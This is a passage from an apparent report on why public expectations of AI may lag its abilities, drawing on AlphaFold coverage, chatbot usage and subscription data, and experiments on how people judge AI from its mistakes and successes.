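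Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2 to a powerful new laboratory technique, which gives scientists structures without explaining how they form. They add that it was trained mostly on proteins in crystals, so it is best understood as predicting the shape a protein takes under those conditions. Lupas and colleagues are less concerned about the lack of understanding. They consider it a matter of semantics whether a solution must include understanding, and suspect that the problem may have been too hard for the human mind. But they also call AlphaFold 2 a first step, because a protein's sequence determines how it folds, moves and finds its partners as well as its final shape.

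The disagreement is mostly about what "the protein folding problem" means. A chemist who needs to know the shape of a protein's pocket can use an accurate prediction without knowing how the protein folded. Scientists who study protein misfolding diseases also need to understand the folding process, and they can learn little from a correct final structure about where that process goes wrong.

### Benefits so far

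The clearest benefits are to research. Biologists can look up a predicted structure in minutes and use it to interpret incomplete laboratory data, as Lupas and colleagues did. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries. This shows wide interest, but the total counts a student who opened one page the same as a laboratory that relies on the database every day. The title of Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) summarizes both the size of the change and its limits.

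The benefits to patients are much less certain. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more from early idea to approval, and AlphaFold 2 only became available to other researchers in 2021. Even a successful project that started with one of its predictions would probably still be in development. Better structures also help most with the early stages, while many drugs fail later because they are ineffective or unsafe in people.

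Companies are still improving the early stages of drug development. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that its drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. The test was meant to measure performance on unfamiliar cases, which are AlphaFold 3's main weakness. However, the company was assessing its own product, and a benchmark result is not evidence that a medicine works.

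More public data may help other developers catch up. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 structures of molecules bound to proteins within five years. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the project released an open model and 717 new structures in August, about 0.14% of its target.

### What the public knows about AlphaFold

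No pollster appears to have published a survey of how many people have heard of AlphaFold, and nobody seems to have systematically studied its news coverage. It is plausible that few people outside science know what it does, but nobody has measured this. It is also unknown how far public expectations lag behind progress in protein structure prediction, if they do.

The New York Times reported on CASP as early as 1997, under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Lupas and colleagues spoke to journalists about the 2020 result, and Quanta called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date. People who follow science news had several chances to learn about the field, but a reader first needs to know what a protein structure is and why it was hard to predict. 毛 and 杨 have to explain the task in their article, and they describe CASP as the field's "Olympics".

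Work can win a Nobel Prize without being familiar to the public, because scientists nominate the candidates and a committee of specialists judges how important the work is to chemistry. The announcement is in the news for a few days, and much of the coverage is about the winners. After that, most people have no reason to come across AlphaFold again. Its database is free, but its 3.4 million users are only about one in 2,400 of the world's people. A lay person who opens it sees a coloured ribbon and can't easily tell an excellent prediction from a bad one. If a prediction eventually leads to a medicine, patients will see the name of the drug, not the software, years after the advance that made it possible.

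People who have heard of AlphaFold may also expect too much. Someone who read that AI had "solved" protein folding could reasonably conclude that designing drugs had become easy, but AI still has difficulty predicting how tightly a molecule binds. That person's expectations for drug design would be ahead of measured progress, even if other people had never heard that AI could predict protein structures.

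A survey could measure awareness fairly easily, but it would have to allow for people who claim to recognise any scientific-sounding name. Pollsters can include an invented name for comparison. Suppose that 20% of respondents say they have heard of AlphaFold and 12% say they have heard of a system that doesn't exist. If people who don't know AlphaFold claim to recognise it at the same rate, the share who really know the name is

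(20% − 12%) / (100% − 12%) ≈ 9%

The pollster would then have to ask those respondents what AlphaFold does, because they could recognise the name without knowing that it predicts the shapes of proteins.

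## What people outside these fields get to see

Most people will never open a protein database, but about half of American adults now use a chatbot. Their impression of AI depends partly on which model they use and what they ask it. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that differences in these two things explain much of the disagreement about what AI can do. People also learn about AI from the news and from changes in their daily lives, and both can give them an outdated picture.

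### Karpathy's argument

In response to a claim on X that how impressed people are by AI depends entirely on how much they use it to code, Karpathy wrote that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let its mistakes shape their opinion of AI. They also shared videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash, where the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there.

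Other people paid for the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They could give an agent control of a computer and watch it solve problems that would normally take a person days or weeks. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* explains that both groups were describing something real but talking past each other.

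Paying $200 a month for a better model would not have been enough to change the minds of sceptics who asked it only for facts, advice and help with writing, because the largest improvements were in technical work. Karpathy attributed this partly to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and partly to AI companies assigning most of their staff to improving their models at technical work, because businesses pay well for it.

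Karpathy also passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, an agent that became popular early in 2026, may have drawn so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents. That would support the argument, but it is anecdotal, as is Karpathy's impression of the wider debate, which came from posts in one person's feed. Surveys and company data are a better guide to who uses which models and for what.

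### The voice mode's old model

Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 ran on a much older and weaker model than its text chat. When asked, voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which suggested a GPT-4o-era model, though models can be wrong about their own cutoffs. Willison thought many users would not realise that voice mode was weaker, because an AI that can hold a spoken conversation seems like it should be the most advanced one.

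GPT-4o scored about 45 points lower on GPQA Diamond than the best model of February 2026, so someone who used the voice mode to judge how much science AI knew might have badly underestimated it.

OpenAI has since replaced that model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), paid users got a new voice model called GPT-Live-1 in July, and free users got a smaller version. Since September, the voice mode has also been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, depending on the user's plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record another new voice model in October. Willison's example is out of date, although people who saw the videos in spring may not know that.

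Even a better voice mode will make many mistakes that people can film. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with a ChatGPT product lead, reports 250 million weekly voice users, including people who only dictate. If each of them asked one question a week and the model got one in 10,000 badly wrong, it would give 25,000 embarrassing answers every week. People have little reason to share the correct answers, so a viral video is poor evidence of how often the model fails.

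### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (when the question was worded slightly differently), and 24% used them daily. ChatGPT was by far the most common, with 44% of adults using it, compared with 6% for Claude.

The other half of the public did not use chatbots, so the weaknesses of a free chatbot can't have shaped their opinions directly, unless they had tried one and given up. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) lists the reasons they gave Pew. Lack of interest was the most common, at 83%, while 76% did not trust chatbots to be accurate and 55% did not know how to use them. Since 51% of adults don't use chatbots, that 76% is about 39% of all adults. People who stay away because they doubt chatbots' accuracy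 will not find out for themselves if it improves.

YouGov asked Americans what they had ever used AI for in 2025 (*AI Uses*) and again in 2026 (*AI Usage*).

| Have ever used AI to… | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the answer to a question | 51% | 60% |
| Get clarification on complex topics | 33% | 40% |
| Get health advice | 24% | 30% |
| Help with work-related tasks | 27% | 29% |
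| Translate text | 31% | 26% |
| Draft or proofread writing | 28% | 24% |
| Help with homework | 17% | 15% |
| Assist in coding | 12% | 11% |

About 1,100 people answered the poll each year, and in 2026 each person saw only 15 of the 23 tasks. The rise in using AI to look things up is probably real, but most of the other changes could be due to chance. The fall in translation almost certainly doesn't mean people stopped using AI to translate, because anyone who had "ever" done so in 2025 still had in 2026.

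The figures support Karpathy's description of what most people ask for. More than five times as many Americans had used AI to look something up as had used it to code. The share who would not consider using AI for coding rose from 42% to 52%. These people would not see what a better coding agent can do, because they have no code to write.

OpenAI's own data show a similar pattern worldwide. The company uses a language model to sort a million ChatGPT requests a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the results to September 2026. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, made up 28.1% of requests, and writing 21.4%. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6%.

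That fall does not mean people lost interest in technical work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes Codex and company accounts, and warns that the sample probably underrepresents technical use. Many programmers have presumably moved from the chat window to Codex. ChatGPT has also grown. If total requests tripled over those two years, the number of technical requests would have stayed about level even as their share fell by two-thirds. The data are good evidence that people who use only the ordinary chat window see little technical work, but not that technical work is rare.

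### Who pays, and what they get

Bank records suggest that few American households pay for AI themselves. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *Not quite mAInstream*, found that about 3% of Bank of America's customer households did. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, reports a figure of about 2% from another bank, PNC, compared with roughly 25% for streaming.

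In the investment firm Goodwater's *2026 consumer survey* (2026), 46% of AI users said they paid for at least one subscription. About 80% of respondents used AI, so around 37% of the whole sample would be paying, more than ten times the banks' figures. Bank records leave out accounts that employers pay for, and may leave out subscriptions billed through an app store. But Goodwater's sample of 1,554 people was probably unusually keen on AI, since Pew found that only half of adults used chatbots. The banks' figures are more convincing for household spending because they don't depend on what people remember or count as a subscription.

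Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reports that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide pay for it, or about one in 12. The share who pay for themselves is smaller, because the paying users include people with company accounts, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活用户破12亿，付费用户超1亿* (2026), an automatically generated news brief.

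The difference between free and paid access has changed since Karpathy wrote. In June 2026, free users could send ChatGPT's default model 10 messages every five hours before OpenAI switched them to a weaker one, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). In August, OpenAI removed the limit on ordinary text chats and gave free users a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* also lists an option called Think for questions that need more reasoning.

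After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the plans differed mainly in the model that subscribers could use in an ordinary chat:

| Plan | Best model in ordinary chat |
|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5.6 Luna, with the Think option |
| Plus ($20 a month) | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for how long it reasons |
| Pro ($100 a month) | GPT-6 Astra, up to 50 messages a week |
| Pro ($200 a month) | GPT-6 Astra, up to 200 messages a week |

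The message limits for Astra come from Notebookcheck, and The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* describes the slider. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that Plus subscribers could also use Astra, but only in Codex and in Work, an agent for longer tasks such as producing reports and spreadsheets. A subscriber who paid $20 a month and used only the chat window would therefore not have used OpenAI's best model, although the subscription included it. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free users had limited access to both agents but could use Work only through the desktop app.

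Free users no longer have to rely on a model from a much earlier generation. They are still unlikely to see the best model, or to see any model work on a task for an hour. OpenAI has not said how many free users use Think or the agents.

Someone who tried a chatbot a year ago and stopped has missed more progress than someone who uses a free version today. At METR's latest rate of progress, even the best paid agent of late 2025 could handle software tasks only about a tenth as long as those today's best agent can handle.

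### Why everyday questions hide differences

A benchmark stops separating models once they all score near the maximum, and the same can happen with a person's own questions. Suppose that two models both answer 98% of easy questions correctly. On hard questions, the weaker model succeeds 10% of the time and the stronger one 70%. The difference a user could notice is

difference in success rate = h × (b − a)

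where h is the share of the user's questions that are hard, and a and b are the weaker and stronger models' success rates on them.

| User | Hard questions | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks mostly for facts and recipes | 3% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 1.8 points |
| Programs professionally | 50% | 54% | 84% | 30 points |

If the person who wants facts and recipes asks each model 100 questions, the weaker one will fail about five times and the stronger one about three. In roughly three out of ten such comparisons, the stronger model will by chance do no better than the weaker one. The programmer needs only 20 tasks to see a clear difference, because the weaker model will fail about nine of them and the stronger one about three.

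The example also assumes that users notice every failure. If they overlook half of the wrong facts, the two models will look even more alike. Both users can honestly report what they saw, but only the programmer will have seen much progress.

Nobody appears to have measured how many everyday requests are easy in this sense. OpenAI sorts requests by topic, not difficulty, and its "practical guidance" category could include both a pancake recipe and a question about an unusual combination of medicines. Questions that are easy for people can be hard for models. The old voice mode failed the car wash question, which a child could answer, so an everyday question can reveal a difference between two models if only one has the weakness it tests.

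AI companies do work on everyday conversation, but users may find the improved answers more pleasant without concluding that the model has become more capable. When OpenAI updated a widely used model in June 2026 to give better advice and help with planning, it described the answers as "more tasteful and cohesive". Code that used to fail and now works is much clearer evidence of improvement.

### What people think AI is

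Poll results also depend on which technology people have in mind when they answer. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the people in Pew's February survey what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a specific one. 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models. Coding agents and scientific tools were not among the categories that at least 3% of people named.

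Someone who thinks of a chatbot when asked about AI may therefore be rating a very different system from the one that solved FrontierMath. However, respondents were asked only for the first thing that came to mind, so their answers do not show that they were unaware of other kinds of AI.

Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. In YouGov's polls over the same two years, the share who expected AI to beat professional programmers within a decade hardly changed, perhaps because much of what people heard about AI was not about its abilities.

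### How news outlets choose AI stories

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources journalists cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Product launches are easier to report than gradual improvement on a benchmark because they have a date, a spokesperson and a claim about what is new. Readers who see every new model described as a breakthrough also can't easily tell large advances from small ones, and may reasonably start to ignore such claims. This would explain why frequent coverage did not raise expectations, but it is a guess, because Brennen and colleagues studied articles, not readers.

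*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examines 30 years of coverage in The New York Times. Discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI became more common in later years. Optimistic coverage should raise expectations, so the study gives little support to the idea that newspapers made the public underestimate AI.

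Both studies predate ChatGPT, so the coverage has probably changed. Newspapers now widely report AI's mathematical results, such as those from the 2025 and 2026 olympiads, but stories about lawsuits, jobs and company finances compete for the same readers. Someone can read about AI every day and learn a lot about its effects on society without learning how well it writes code.

### From capability to daily life

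People who don't follow AI closely may judge its progress by how much their own lives have changed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such changes come slowly, even when AI methods improve fast. After researchers develop a new method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work before the economy as a whole benefits much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

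Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised production around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After hospitals adopted the tool, it turned out to miss two-thirds of cases, which gives them good reason to be slow to rely on the next one.

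People can try AI without depending on it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Someone looking for AI's effects in an ordinary office at that time would have found few, whatever the models could do.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reply that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies, partly because individuals, including doctors, can use a chatbot without waiting for their employers to introduce one. They also expect highly capable AI to do much of the work of putting itself to use. It might, for example, redesign a factory, which a motor could not do.

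The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Chatbot use among American adults rose by about half between 2024 and early 2026, and mathematicians began to acknowledge AI in their papers within months. Neither change required a regulator's permission or a new building. But only 38% of employed Americans told Pew that they used chatbots for tasks at work, and individual enthusiasm can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years. Current data on chatbot use can't show whether AI will eventually remove such delays.

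Some effects of AI will be hard to see even when they arrive. If an AI agent fixes a fault in a banking app, the customer notices only that the app works and has no reason to think about how well AI can program.

Even if AI has changed little in daily life, people may be wrong to conclude that it can do little. Surveys have measured how quickly people adopt AI, but not how much they judge its abilities by the changes they see around them.

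### Evidence that exposure is not enough

If people's views depended mainly on which models they had used, the groups with the best access should expect the most of AI. Richer people fit this pattern. Households that earn more than $125,000 account for a large share of those that pay for AI, according to Bowley and Wadford, and richer respondents to YouGov's 2025 poll had much higher expectations for software. But education or the kind of work people do could explain both facts.

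Differences between age groups are a problem for the argument. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, and Bowley and Wadford found that younger generations also account for a large share of the households that pay for AI. Yet in 2025 the under-30s expected less of AI in software, translation and research than the oldest respondents did. Some younger people may have seen enough mistakes to become sceptical, while some older people may have formed high expectations without testing them.

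Pew's finding that people under 30 are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society is weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. Pew asked whether the impact would be good or bad, not how capable AI was. A student who expects AI to take junior programmers' jobs may be pessimistic because they think it is very capable.

People can also use advanced tools regularly and still misjudge them. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their estimates of AI's impact far more than the public did. They may have used better models, or they may simply have paid more attention to published results, which anyone can do without a subscription.

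There is good evidence that most people use AI for everyday questions and do not pay for it, but much weaker evidence that this causes them to underestimate AI. Researchers could test the link by giving a random half of a group of free users a paid agent for a month, with help choosing tasks, and then asking the whole group what AI can do. OpenAI gave all free users a newer model in August 2026, but this is a poorer test because everyone got it at about the same time. If expectations have risen since then, the news about the Riemann hypothesis could explain the rise just as well.

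## How people infer what AI can do

Nobody can try a model on every task it might do, so people generalise from the few answers they have seen or heard about. They often use rules that work well for judging other people. Experiments suggest that these rules sometimes make them expect too little of AI and sometimes too much.

### What an easy mistake reveals

A teacher who sees a student fail an easy question can reasonably expect the student to fail a hard one too. Whether the same inference works for AI depends on how often strong models fail easy questions. The figures below are invented.

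| | Fails the easy question | Solves the hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 2% | 80% |
| Weak student | 30% | 10% |
| Strong AI model | 20% | 80% |
| Weak AI model | 30% | 10% |

If half the students are strong, the chance that a random student solves the hard problem is 45%. After the student fails the easy question, the chance that the student is strong drops to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 6%

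and the chance of solving the hard problem drops to about 14%.

Someone who is equally unsure whether an AI model is strong or weak also starts with a 45% chance that it solves the hard problem. But strong models fail this easy question almost as often as weak ones, so a failure is only slight evidence that a model is weak. The chance that the model is strong falls only to 40%, and the chance that it solves the hard problem falls only to 38%. Someone who judges the model as if it were a student will say 14%, which is 24 points too low.

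### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move was difficult or impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution refined them over millions of years, while mathematics is recent and still takes conscious effort.

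Moravec was comparing abstract reasoning with perception and movement, so his paradox does not directly explain why a language model would fail the car wash question, but it does fit some recent results. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on tasks that economists use in experiments to make participants work. The models scored 100% on addition, which economists had considered demanding, but had trouble counting zeros, which economists had considered easier. This difficulty was largely visual. The models also had trouble with sudoku, which many people find hard too.

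People and models sometimes find the same things difficult. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered 71% of a set of everyday reasoning questions correctly, about the same as the best open model in the comparison. Small changes in wording led both to make mistakes. For example, people were right 92% of the time when an event probably changed the state of something, but only 79% when the wording made such a change unlikely. People tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, which suggests they were not simply being careless.

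*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, warns against concluding from isolated failures that a model lacks an ability. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer without noticing that Noah built it. Few would conclude from this mistake that a person can't understand questions.

### Generalising from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how seeing a single answer from a language model changes people's expectations of it. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks in areas such as mathematics, law and literature.

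For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to predict their reactions to 10,000 new pairs. It predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

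This supports the idea that mistakes on easy tasks lower expectations more than successes on easy tasks raise them. But the 46% and 32% are predictions of how often people would change their minds, and they don't measure by how much. Most pairs also had no effect, so a chatbot's failure on a question about driving may not make people doubt its mathematics.

In other experiments, people generalised more widely. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. Part of the difference may be that Vafa and colleagues asked about an unnamed model, while real chatbots do everything under one name, which encourages a single overall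 impression.

Vafa and colleagues also compared people's likely expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If people used a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. If they required 99% confidence, GPT-4 matched them least well, but only slightly (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model, where 1 is perfect). A more capable model can therefore be riskier to rely on if its successes persuade people to use it for tasks where it fails.

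### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested directly whether people assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as they do. They call this projection and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, people correctly judge how difficult tasks are for AI, and if it is 1, they assume tasks are exactly as difficult for AI as for themselves.

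Researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how many adults got each one wrong. They then gave the problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

One group of 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do, and another group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups earned money for accurate predictions. The first group's average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right, but they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was about 8 points too high, and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, which was about 17 points too low.

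Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on another problem and revised a prediction. Success raised their expectations more when the problem was hard. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate an extra 0.164 points for each point of difficulty, so success on a problem that 87% of people fail would raise expectations by about 13 points more than success on one that 7% fail. Failure lowered expectations more when the problem was easy, but the difference was smaller, at about 5 points.

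On these figures, news that AI has solved very hard problems should raise public expectations considerably, which does not fit well with a lag. But that depends on people recognising that the problems are hard, and the participants had just worked through similar ones. In the first round of another experiment by the same researchers, participants did not work through any problems, and many misjudged which of two sets was harder for people, although one was mostly grade-school mathematics and the other mostly high-school. Lay people must find it much harder to judge the difficulty of a GPQA question that defeated skilled non-specialists with web access, whereas everyone can tell that the car wash question is easy. If people recognise easy failures but not hard successes, projection will make them expect too little of AI.

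ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, and a current model would probably solve nearly all of these school problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people reason about AI than of which mistakes they make now.

### When projection makes people expect too much

In the second round of that experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best strategy was to give the AI only the high-school problems.

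For half the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the others, it was described as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The black-box group also made the best choice more often (73% against 55%). Participants who assumed that problems hard for people were also hard for Morgan probably reasoned that if it did well on hard problems, it must also do well on easy ones. In the first round, with 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to choose the AI for everything, but there was no clear sign that more of them made the best choice.

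Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers and two useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers that a person might have given after misunderstanding the question, and half saw stranger ones. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it was an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food brands was a strange one.

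Strange answers reduced participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy 80% more than understandable ones. Of those who had seen strange answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used the chatbot. These numbers are so small that the effect on use is uncertain. The choice of links is stronger evidence that people judge a mistake by how human it looks, as well as by how much it harms them.

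### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

Researchers studied how people react to machines' mistakes long before chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, the task was to use business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

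The statistical model was more accurate than people in all five studies. In the second stage, people's average errors were between 20% and 30% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and nearly twice as large when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's predictions, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a person. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own predictions fell much less after they saw their own mistakes, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop could have been due to chance.

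Later experiments, including one with a language model, found that blatant mistakes put people off more than answers that were just as wrong but less obviously so. But participants also avoided another person who had made the same blatant mistake, so people may not always be harsher on machines.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency in people who had not seen an algorithm fail. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some were told that the number came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured the effect of the advice as

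weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would revise that to about 150 on an algorithm's advice and 147 on other people's.

These results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, also chose it more often than they chose a person. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes seems to explain much of the difference. Expertise also matters. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithms than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

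*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, so access to information does not seem to remove it. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed research that had reported a general preference for human doctors, and found that patients preferred AI when they knew it had performed better.

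People can refuse to use an algorithm without thinking it performs badly. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes doubts about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of choosing one. Both probably affected Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. Participants' confidence in the model fell, but most of those who were equally confident in the model and the person still chose the person. Only their doubts about the model's ability are evidence that expectations lag.

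### Too much trust in single answers

People also tend to believe an answer when they see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that language models' answers were correct. Participants saw the models' explanations but not the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. On multiple-choice questions with ordinary explanations, participants substantially overestimated the models' accuracy.

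The participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-3.5, they would have rated the correct one higher only about 59% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's own probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. People therefore probably overestimated the models' accuracy by more than they would in everyday use, and current models are much more accurate. But users still have difficulty judging answers to questions they can't answer themselves. When participants changed a model's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

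A person can trust individual AI answers too much and still expect too little of AI in general. Someone might accept a chatbot's wrong date for a battle because the explanation sounds convincing, and also assume that no AI could solve an unsolved problem in mathematics. The second mistake comes from guessing how AI would do on a task that person has never seen it attempt. Correcting one mistake could make the other worse. For example, warning people about chatbots' errors might lead them to check more answers, but also lower their expectations of AI in areas where those are already too low.

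People can also overestimate how useful AI is, as the programmers in METR's first trial did when they misjudged their own speed. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies in which people overestimated the benefits of AI on simple tasks. An AI can answer a simple question correctly without saving time if the user could have answered it just as quickly.

### The AI effect

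People sometimes stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect, and chess and speech recognition are common examples. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described it in 2004 as a recurring pattern in the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as mere computation once they understand how it works.

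This pattern would help explain why impressive results leave some people unmoved, but most of the evidence is anecdotes from people who build or write about AI. Few if any experiments seem to have tested how the public's view of a task changes after AI solves it.

Changing one's mind about what a task requires can also be reasonable. A program that plays chess brilliantly but can do nothing else is good evidence that chess does not require general intelligence. The argument that GPQA measures retrieval rather than reasoning could be the AI effect or a fair criticism of the benchmark. One way to tell is to check whether the critic made the same argument before AI did well on the benchmark.

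The AI effect creates an expectation lag only if it changes what people think AI can do, not just what they call intelligent. It could do this through projection. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants raised their expectations more when ChatGPT solved problems that were hard for people. If people decide, once AI has solved a problem, that it was easy for a machine, they have less reason to expect AI to solve other hard problems. Researchers could test this by asking people how difficult a task is and what else AI can do, telling a random half that AI has solved the task, and then asking everyone again.

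### Experiments on changing expectations

A single demonstration can change what people expect, as Dreyfuss and Raux found when they showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers. But people may learn less from using a model than one might hope. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants completed three tasks with versions of GPT or Claude. They were first shown a model name and scores for reasoning, creativity and speed. A third saw the name and scores of the model they were about to use, and the rest saw those of a stronger or weaker one. Participants' ratings depended more on what they had been led to expect than on how well the model performed.

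If this also holds outside the laboratory, giving free users a better model might not change their opinion much unless someone also tells them what it can do. But the experiment was small, with nine people for each combination of actual and advertised model. Participants also used the models for only one session, whereas someone who works with a coding agent for a month would see many more of its successes and failures.

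Information about an algorithm can affect whether people use it. In five studies described in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, 1,167 participants used algorithms more for financial or health tasks if the algorithms were labelled "learning". Such a label may help because people take it to mean that past mistakes are a poor guide to future performance. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not.

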